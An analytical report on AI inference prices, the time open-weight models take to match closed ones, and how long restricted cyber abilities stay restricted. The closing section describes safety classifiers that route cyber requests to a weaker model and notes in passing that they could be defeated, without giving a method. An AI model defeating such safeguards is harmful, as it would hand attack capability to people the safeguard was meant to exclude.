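In the most striking example, OpenAI's o3 scored 81 per cent on GPQA Diamond at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of about 725-fold. GPQA Diamond is a widely used multiple-choice exam, the easiest kind of test to tune a model for, so the example probably exaggerates how much cheaper practical work became.

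These comparisons work only if cost and score are fixed together. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, points out that some agents keep scoring higher as evaluators spend more on them. Evaluators can report such an agent's score at a stated budget or at the point where extra spending stops raising it much, and two studies that use different methods will report different costs for the same ability.

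### When a cheaper token buys a dearer answer

Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, so the answer costs 2 cents. Its successor costs $4 per million but uses 20,000 tokens, including its reasoning, so its answer costs 8 cents. The price per token has fallen by 60 per cent, but the cost of the task has quadrupled.

If the old model's answer was good enough, the customer can keep using that model for 2 cents, and the cost of that level of ability hasn't risen. If only the new model gets the question right, the customer is paying 8 cents for something nobody could buy before. The cost of a fixed level of ability can rise only if sellers raise the old model's price or withdraw it. Gundlach and colleagues found some price increases in their data, generally because the cheapest host had stopped offering an old model.

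The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in those eight months, even though GPT-5.2 cost about three times as much per token.

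At the frontier, token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model available at the time on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. About half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, and the share was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* describes subscribers who feel that their monthly credits run out sooner with each new release.

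### An index of the whole market

A statistical agency that wants to know what happened to AI prices in general can't follow only the cheapest model at each level. Zhu tried to cover the market, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. He matched these to a capability scale that he had estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, with a method similar to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each listing in each month he fitted

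log(price) = α + β · θ + δₜ

where θ is the model's capability, β is how much the price rises with capability, and δₜ is the general price level in month t for a model of constant capability. Economists call the result a hedonic index. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by 0.51 log points a year. A fall of x log points is a fall of 1 − e⁻ˣ, so this is about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent.

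Agencies often use a simpler method called matched models, which compares the price of the same product from one month to the next. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics does this for software. In Zhu's data, this method gives a fall of only 0.07 log points, or 7 per cent, a year, because sellers seldom change the price of an existing AI model. They release a better one at a similar price, and the method ignores the improvement. The average price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 log points a year, but their greater capability was worth 0.58, which leaves the fall of 0.51 after adjusting for capability.

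An August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported faster falls of 0.73 and 0.10 log points, or about 52 and 10 per cent a year. Zhu replaced these figures in November after finding that prices for August, the last month of data, came from live websites, while all earlier prices came from archived pages. The apparent drop in August came from this change of source. Among 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero.

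The revised estimate is still uncertain. Zhu suspects that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models had leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changes the ranking of the models but lowers the estimated decline to between 29 and 32 per cent a year, depending on how he treats measurement error. The estimate changes because a hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale, and those distances can be wrong even when the ranking is right. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared in the data, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026.

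Zhu can't say whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. One version of his per-task index rises by 0.31 log points a year from April 2025, another rises by 0.79 from September 2025, and a third falls by 0.48 from March 2026. All the intervals include zero. Zhu has withdrawn the August paper's claim that the buyer's price per task "stopped falling". The data behind that claim included only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, which he had applied to every earlier month. He recommends measuring token use every month.

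The table converts the main estimates into the price, a year later, of AI that costs $100 today at a fixed level of ability.

| Estimate | Period | Price a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: cheapest model above a score, per token (median) | 2023 to 2025 | $2 |
| Emberson and Roodman: cheapest way to reach a score, all tokens counted | 2023 to 2026 | $8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues: benchmark run at a given score | 2024 to 2025 | $10 to $20 |
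| Zhu: all listings at constant capability, per token | 2025 to 2026 | $60 |
| Zhu: matched models, per token | 2025 to 2026 | $93 |

The difference between tracking the cheapest models and tracking the whole market explains only part of the gap between $2 and $60. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed capability in his own data, its price fell by 37 per cent a year for a median level and by 57 per cent for a higher one. Those declines are far smaller than 50-fold, so the period and the choice of threshold must also matter a great deal.

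How fast prices fall also depends on which models people buy. Zhu's main index gives an unused listing the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, a related index fell about 7-fold over the year when unweighted and about 21-fold when weighted by the tokens people bought. The records come from a single marketplace whose customers can switch models easily, and a company that has built its software around one model won't save as much. For a buyer who does switch, the best estimate for 2023 to 2026 seems to be a fall of 5-fold to 13-fold a year. Zhu's index moved little in early 2026, so this rate shouldn't be projected far ahead.

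### The top and the bottom of the price list

Cheap models have fallen in price faster than expensive ones. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and estimated that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models (under $0.50 per million input tokens), every 1.55 years for the middle tier and every 3.6 years for flagships (over $5).

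The trends fit the data badly. Time explains 19 per cent of the variation in prices in the economy tier, 31 per cent in the middle tier and 3 per cent in the flagship tier. Du also defines the tiers by price, so a model that drops below $5 no longer counts as a flagship, which limits how far the flagship tier's price can fall. In addition, Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship but starts the middle tier's trend with GPT-4's price of $30. The half-lives are therefore weak evidence, though OpenAI's recent prices show the same contrast more clearly.

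| OpenAI model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (flagship) | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (flagship) | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (middle) | November 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (economy), at launch | July 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 30 July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
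| GPT-6 Luna (economy) | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The flagship prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which lists the new Astra at 20 per cent less than the old one. The economy model's input price fell tenfold between July and September. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes July's 80 per cent cut to more efficient systems. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that OpenAI was under pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models and made the cut only three weeks after launching the model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* reports that OpenAI did not change the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its top model. In September, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half its predecessor's promotional rate, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Sol And Luna, Slashing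 API Prices 50%*.

According to Xataka, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, which puts its price between those of Sol and Astra. These are all list prices, and large customers may negotiate discounts that outsiders can't see.

Du's records of reasoning models show how quickly a rival can remove a premium. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, many times the typical price of a model that didn't reason. DeepSeek then released R1 at $0.55. Du concludes that the premium reflected market power rather than cost, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. That goes a little too far, because DeepSeek may have had a cheaper design or accepted losses to win customers. The premium returned in the next quarter, when the reasoning models in Du's records cost $10 and the others $0.43.

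### Does the newest ability stay expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that high running costs will be a lasting burden on AI. He argues that reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Developers can spread the one-time cost of training over all their customers, but the cost of longer outputs recurs with every use.

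He supports this with a chart that OpenAI published for o1. When the model used 100 times more computing power to answer, its score on competition mathematics rose from about 20 to about 80 per cent. When OpenAI used 100 times more computing power for RL, the score rose only from about 33 to about 66 per cent, roughly half as much. By that reckoning, it would take two successive 100-fold increases in computing power for RL, or 10,000 times as much, to match the gain from using 100 times more to answer.

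In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that new abilities are often expensive at first but doubts they stay that way. Developers can distil large models into smaller ones, teach models to reason more briefly and run them on better chips. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch also considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable, because OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axes, and because other research has found that one RL method can improve scores more than twice as steeply as another.

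Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, adds that the cost of using AI for a task should be compared with what people would charge for the same task. A company might pay $50,000 for work that would otherwise take a team several months.

Much of this dispute arises because Ord and Epoch are describing different costs. Ord is describing what the newest ability costs when it arrives, and the 3-fold to 18-fold yearly rise in frontier costs supports him. Epoch's claim is about how that cost changes afterwards, and is supported by the 13-fold yearly fall. They still disagree about whether the fall will continue. Epoch concedes that models below a certain size may never be good general agents, and that distilled models tend to be brittle and look better on benchmarks than they are.

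Very long tasks are the hardest case for Epoch's view. Suppose a model completes half of all tasks of length H, and its chance of success halves again with each further H. A task of length T then takes 2^(T/H) attempts on average. If one attempt costs 1/r of what a person would charge, the model is cheaper only while 2^(T/H) is less than r, which means

T < H · log₂(r)

If each attempt costs a hundredth of the human price, the model is worth using on tasks up to 6.6H long. Cutting the price by another factor of ten raises that limit by only about 50%, to 10H, whereas doubling the length of task the model can do reliably would double the limit. This calculation assumes that attempts fail independently and that the buyer can recognise a success for free. In practice checking each attempt also costs money, so on long tasks cheaper tokens do little to make up for low reliability.

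### Prices that can tell the two worlds apart

The price of a fixed level of ability could fall steeply whether ability becomes ubiquitous or concentrated. Competition among many firms would lower it, and so would a single leader that sold its older abilities cheaply. OpenAI has done something close to the latter. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports Artificial Analysis's tests of two new OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship released in September 2026, cost $6.24 per task, and in November GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same for $1.01. The price of that level of ability fell to about a sixth in eleven weeks, and customers could get the lower price without leaving OpenAI.

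A high price for the newest model doesn't settle the question either, because hard tasks may simply need a lot of computing power. It is more informative to divide the cost of today's best ability by today's cost of the level that was best a year ago. If frontier costs have risen h-fold over the year and the older level has become g times cheaper, then

ratio = h × g

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of 3 to 18 for h and 5 to 10 for g would give a ratio between 15 and 180. A forecaster should record h and g separately because a large ratio can come from g alone, in which case anyone who could afford last year's best model can afford this year's. If h keeps rising, the newest ability goes increasingly to customers with large budgets while older abilities spread, an outcome Gundlach and colleagues warn about.

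The late-2026 evidence on h is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $4.00 per task, down from $6.24. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than both, and OpenAI claims that Astra beat it at 5 per cent of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. If that is roughly right, the model leading the index costs far more to run than its closest rivals. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a lower one, and that Fable's score covered 113 tasks and Astra's 122. A forecast about h should therefore specify which index and reasoning setting define "today's best".

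The ratio measures what buyers can afford, not how many sellers there are. To learn that, a forecaster can check which companies offer last year's level of ability near the lowest price. Several unrelated companies at that price would point towards ubiquity. If the only cheap seller is the company that first reached that level, customers still depend on it. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and middling costs on GPQA Diamond, while closed models mostly had the highest scores. That is consistent with older abilities being widely available while a few firms have the most capable models.

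The speed of the first price cuts is also a signal. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that a company with a new ability can charge extra until rivals catch up, which would explain why costs fall fastest at the beginning. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* calls this extra charge a scarcity premium. If the initial fall slowed from 66 per cent a quarter to something like 30 per cent, rivals might be taking longer to match each new record. Slower engineering progress could have the same effect, so the signal is stronger if the number of cheap sellers also shrinks. None of these measures covers an ability that its maker keeps for itself, because it has no posted price.

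## How far open-weight models trail, from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A low price may not last if only one company offers it. Published weights let other companies compete on price, so how far open-weight models trail helps determine how long customers depend on closed-model companies for a new ability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed models when it came out in January 2025, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot, another Chinese company, published its weights on 4 November 2026. These figures suggest the lag has halved. Other estimates for 2026 range from one month to ten, and analysts disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure it.

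### Why the lag grows by a day every day

Raschka uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate, which puts it in the same statistical family as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each open-weight model, Raschka looks for the first day on which customers could use a closed model with the same score or a higher one. The lag on any date is then

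lag = date − T(s)

where s is the score of the best open-weight model and T(s) is the day a closed model first reached that score.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was therefore 64 days on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although Kimi's score hadn't changed. T(s), here 1 September, stays the same until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Until then the lag grows by one day each day, and then it drops suddenly.

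If each new open-weight leader starts L days behind and keeps its place for G days, the average lag is

average lag = L + G/2

With L at 64 days and G at 120, the average lag is 124 days. Using the same models and scores, an analyst who measures only on release days would report a lag of about two months, while one who averages over every day would report about four.

The measured lag also depends on which day counts as the release. When Artificial Analysis (2026) first scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, customers could send requests to the model but nobody could download it, because Moonshot had only said it planned to publish the weights. Raschka uses the day the weights became public, when K3 was 95 days behind.

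### Epoch's daily average

The four-month lag that Epoch AI averaged over the days of early 2026 depends on how it decides whether a closed model is significantly better than an open one. Epoch uses a technique called the bootstrap. It samples its benchmark scores at random to make a new set, in which some scores appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the whole index to that set. It repeats this many times and compares the open and closed models within each set. This pairing matters because a set with many hard benchmarks can shift both models' scores together. If the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the sets, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up.

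The choice of rule could halve the estimated lag for Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6 in Epoch's published scores. The closed frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so comparing the estimated scores alone gives a lag of five months. But suppose K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro, and the GPT-5.2 models that followed it, in just over 5 per cent of the redrawn sets. Then closed models would not have been clearly ahead until 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9, and the lag would be about two and a half months.

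The stricter comparison can be unreasonable too. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from 7 April, has an estimated score of 149.94, and GPT-5, from 7 August 2025, has exactly 150. By that comparison, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind and still hadn't caught up with GPT-5, even though their scores differ by only 0.06 points and each has an uncertainty range about ten points wide.

The 5 per cent rule can make an open model with few test results appear to catch up sooner, because the less certain a model's score is, the more easily it comes out ahead in one redrawn set in twenty. Epoch's four-month estimate is therefore best read as the low end, with the six months from the stricter rule as the alternative.

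Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by an average of 8 points on its index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. If five points still correspond to a doubling in task length, as Epoch AI found when it launched the index, closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models can.

In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points. The increase since then is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the earlier lag is an average over nearly three years and the later one covers five months. The two gaps also aren't measured in quite the same units. In October Epoch compared the 7-point gap to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in its May table, which uses a refitted index.

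### Tests that developers can't see

The study that timed DeepSeek-R1 against o1-preview used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded the time from when the first closed model passed each threshold to when the first open-weight model did.

Suppose closed models score 50 per cent in January, 55 in March and 62 in May, and an open-weight model then scores 62 in August. Raschka's method gives a lag of three months. The threshold method gives lags of seven months at the 50 per cent level, five at 55 and three at 60, for an average of five. A single open release can therefore produce several lags, most of them longer than the time between its release and that of the closed model it matches.

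The trend depends on whether each of these waits is dated by its start or its end. The backward-looking view uses the day the open model caught up, and shows how old the ability of today's best open model is. The forward-looking view uses the day the closed model took the lead, and shows how long that lead lasted. Some recent leads haven't ended, so averaging only the completed waits by start date would leave out the slowest cases and make recent lags look shorter than they are. The researchers therefore use the backward-looking view.

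The final count was about 110 waits. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

The most likely reasons for the difference are heavier tuning to public tests, which Epoch also suspects, and test questions left in the training data. Testing conditions may explain some of it. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they use other companies that host the same weights, and those companies sometimes run a model slightly wrong. Some private tests have also been exposed to closed-model developers. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and questions from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have passed through closed-model developers' APIs. Hosting errors and this exposure would both make the lag on private tests look too long.

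The researchers suspect that the lag is even longer on real work, because large closed-model companies learn from many business customers and depend less on benchmark scores. They call this speculation. But most buyers want help with tasks that appear in no public test, so the private figure seems the better guide for them, even allowing for the testing problems.

### One pair of models, several lags

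Estimates of DeepSeek-R1's lag differ by source. In the comparison in RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), R1 beat every other model, open or closed, on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, so it had no lag. It passed several of the 17-benchmark study's thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, which agrees with Raschka's 130 days. SemiAnalysis combined several reasoning tests into one score and found R1 still 12.1 points behind o1-preview. DeepSeek's updated version closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

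Estimates of the lag vary even more for DeepSeek-V3, released a month before R1. yaroslavvb applies current hard tests to models of every age, and on those V3 equalled Claude 3 Opus, which put it 9.8 months behind. SemiAnalysis used tests from V3's own period and found it nearly level with GPT-4o, which was then seven and a half months old. On Epoch's October 2025 scores, the first closed model to pass V3's level was o1-preview, released only three and a half months before V3.

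These results can all be correct because models don't improve evenly, so which model is ahead, and by how long, depends on the test. RedMonk found that open models took 18 months to match GPT-4 on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and 13 months on a programming test. They matched Claude Opus 4.6 after three months on GPQA Diamond and one month on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test. RedMonk warns that developers report most of these scores themselves and that test questions may have leaked into training data, so the one-month figure deserves the least weight.

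Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows the same unevenness in its comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supports open models but includes results that count against them. K3 ranked first for website code in blind votes by developers. On a test of command-line work, it scored 88.3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, so judges would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. Most of the scores came from the companies selling the models.

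Mozilla also calculated a lag from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. If closed models double their task length every d months, a lag of L months means that they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

ratio = 2^(L/d)

With a lag L of 4.4 months and a doubling time d of 5.5 months, the ratio is 1.74. Opus 4.6 could complete about half of all 12-hour tasks, so an open model behind by that ratio would complete about half of all 7-hour tasks. The estimated lag depends on the doubling time. If d were four months, the same ratio would imply a lag of only 3.2 months. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and it may be partly luck that the result is close to Epoch's four months.

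### Growing, shrinking or flat

The published trends point in different directions.

| Measure | Most recent lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb: one index, on release days | 3.4 months (June 2026) | Down from 9.8 months in December 2024 |
| SemiAnalysis: first closed model of each era | 4.8 or 6 months | Roughly halves with each era |
| Raschka: Progress Index, on release days | 64 days (November 2026) | Up and down: 71, 130, 95 and 64 days |
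| Epoch AI: average over every day | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly up from 3 months |
| 17-benchmark study: time to pass each threshold | 4 to 6 months public, 8 to 10 private | Up since January 2025 |

SemiAnalysis makes the strongest claim. It divides language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the early era, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the reasoning era, they took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

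SemiAnalysis sensibly argues that a new era needs new tests, since everyone eventually does well on the old ones. But three eras allow only two comparisons, and the second depends on a judgement. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable model of its kind, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so by that measure the lag fell from 8.5 months to 6, much less than a halving.

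The trends in yaroslavvb's data and the 17-benchmark study differ partly because they have different starting points. The lag is longest in yaroslavvb's data at DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, and shortest in the 17-benchmark study around DeepSeek-R1, a month later. A trend in the lag will tend to fall if it starts from V3 and rise if it starts from R1. The index yaroslavvb uses also includes tests designed for 2026, on which models from 2023 score so low that their order is partly noise.

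The trend toward a shorter lag seems to disappear when more tests are combined. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking steadily since the summer of 2024, fast enough to reach zero on the date in his title. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag barely changed over time, staying just under five months. He notes that much of the recent improvement in models has been in coding, so an index that weights coding heavily can show open models catching up even if their lag in other areas is unchanged.

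Dborin's flat average looks like the most reliable of these trends in general ability, because it depends least on any one test or starting date. Its data end in June 2026, before Kimi K3 and the events that led some commentators to expect a wider gap.

### From three points to eighteen

On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the difference between the best closed and best open models swung widely during 2026.

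| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 |
| 17 June | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 (weights promised) | 3 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

Together, the June, July and November scores seem to show open models almost catching up by July and then falling as far behind as they had been before. The June and July scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Artificial Analysis, except GLM-5.2's, which yaroslavvb recorded. The November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

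Kimi K3 scored 57 in July and its successor scored 47 in November, but Artificial Analysis changed the test in between. The successor almost certainly isn't worse, so the scale must have moved. Raschka (2026) points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that differences between scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

Harder tests can widen the gap between two models' scores even if the models haven't changed. Under the ECI's formula, models rated 150 and 158 would score 98.5 and 99.7 per cent on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.21. If the difficulty were 155 and the slope the same, they would score 26 and 65 per cent, a gap of 39 percentage points instead of about one.

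The new version may also be a better measure. Its nine tests fall into four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. When it introduced the version on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that most of the index used private data for the first time. Open-weight models lag further on private benchmarks, so the new version should show a larger gap, some of which probably already existed in July.

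Some of the widening was recent. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and by December Fable 5.2 led Kimi by 31 points on the Progress Index. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an earlier Fable on that index in only 64 days, compared with K3's 95, so open-weight models' ability to catch up does not appear to have collapsed. Earlier in November, PYMNTS had reported that the gap was narrowing again, partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

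Nobody could yet calculate a dependable lag on the new version of the Intelligence Index, because that requires scores for older closed models on the same tests. On 2 November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's collection had a total score on the new version.

### Where "up to nine months" comes from

Tom's Hardware also reported in November 2026 that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The article cites Mozilla for a lag of three to six months (Mozilla's own calculation was 4.4 months) and suggests that the lag would grow to "an estimated nine months" if obstacles to distillation held back Chinese developers further. It doesn't say who made the estimate or how, so the nine-month figure is a conditional guess rather than a measurement.

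The article gives one measured lag, six to seven months between Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, and attributes it to Epoch AI. The figure appears in a discussion of cybersecurity, where the lag can differ from the general one.

A nine-month lag isn't extreme. The 17-benchmark study had already found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks before the events that Tom's Hardware describes. But nine months would be a large change on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from 1 September 2026, so the lag would reach nine months only if nobody published a better open-weight model before about 1 June 2027.

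### What copying contributes

To distil a closed model, a developer has to wait until it is available, gather its answers and train on them, so a developer that relied on distillation alone would always be somewhat behind. SemiAnalysis thinks no method stays secret for long, especially with distillation available.

According to Tom's Hardware, many people believe that distillation explains much of China's recent progress, while several leading Chinese companies deny it. In October 2026 Anthropic described improved defences against distillation. Makers of closed models also hide much of the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, which leaves followers with less to learn from on hard problems. Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that this has become a difficulty for DeepSeek.

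Nobody knows how much these defences will lengthen the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence, because Moonshot probably did most of the training before October. Models trained from late 2026 onwards will be a better test, but tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect at about the same time. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the defences or the chip rules caused it.

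Amazon's Ergo suggests that how far an open-weight model trails depends on its maker's priorities as well as on access to chips and to other companies' answers. Ergo led American open-weight models when Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026, and American export rules don't limit Amazon's access to chips. Yet it was 175 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been at its release. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi.

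### Who decides to publish

The lag measures what companies release, which can differ from what they are able to build. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which customers could use only through Meta. Epoch gives Muse Spark an ECI of 155.1, a level the closed frontier had first passed on 5 February. If Meta had published the weights on the day of release, 8 April, the best open-weight model would have been two months behind by the stricter comparison. The actual lag was eight months, because the best open-weight models on Epoch's list that day had not quite reached GPT-5's score.

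Alibaba was already keeping its largest models closed in 2025, though commentators have treated this as a recent change. Epoch's records list Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) and Qwen3-Max (September 2025) as available only through an API, while Alibaba published the weights of smaller Qwen models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November, as API-only too. A similar decision by Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, which have published their leading models, would be a more worrying sign for users of open models.

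Other companies have begun to publish more open models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes new ones from two American companies, after a year in which Chinese developers mostly led. The French company Mistral published Mistral Large 4 in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model scored only 26 on the new Intelligence Index, against Kimi's 47. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so each can profit from a free model that brings customers to its main business. A company that makes its money by selling access to its models has less reason to give the weights away.

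Published weights don't give other companies everything they would need to continue development on their own. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the usual definition of open-source AI requires, so other companies can't repeat the training. If the leading makers stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a day every day until someone else released a better open-weight model.

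### Government decisions on open weights

Governments could also stop developers from publishing weights. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in the introduction to Mozilla's September 2026 report that Washington had recently debated a ban on open weights and "declined it". He adds that an unnamed major American laboratory had returned to open weights during the same six weeks. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and one sentence from him isn't enough to establish how close the ban came or whether officials might consider it again. A forecaster should look for the text of a law or an official order before treating the matter as settled.

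The effect of an American ban on the lag would depend on its form. A ban on publishing open weights would stop Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection but not Moonshot, so the best open-weight model in the world might be no further behind. A ban on hosting or using Chinese models would leave the measured lag unchanged, and a forecast based only on the lag would miss the main effect, which is that law-abiding American companies could no longer use those models.

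Decisions in Beijing could change the lag more, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Without Chinese models, the leader on Raschka's list for 3 December 2026 would be Amazon's Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag that day would rise from 93 days to as much as 177.

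## How long a restricted cyber ability stays restricted

A company can keep an ability scarce by choosing who gets it, even if no law restricts it. Computer security is the best-documented case, because developers have announced which models they held back and two governments have tested the open-weight models that followed.

Cyber ability consists of several skills, and open-weight models can catch up on one months before another, so a restriction has no single end date. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Attacking a whole network also requires carrying out many such steps in the right order. Defenders use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems.

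### Three stages in five months

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a description of the model's abilities and risks, on 7 April 2026, but did not put the model on general sale. Rathod (2026), a blogger who summarised the card, describes this as a judgement call that Anthropic's safety policy didn't require. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main worry was that the model could build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic therefore gave the model to chosen organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

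A rival had a similar ability within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI sold the model to the public with safeguards.

Those safeguards determine how much of the ability the public gets. In June Anthropic released one model as two products. The public version, Fable 5, has classifiers, which are separate programs that detect cyber requests and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Unless somebody defeats the classifiers, Fable 5's customers get the new model's general ability without its full cyber ability. Mythos 5 lacks these safeguards, and Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that only vetted organisations can use it.

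Open weights came next. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos Preview card, and TechInformed confirms that it later did so. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. During the delay, only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. The two weeks ended on 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos Preview card.

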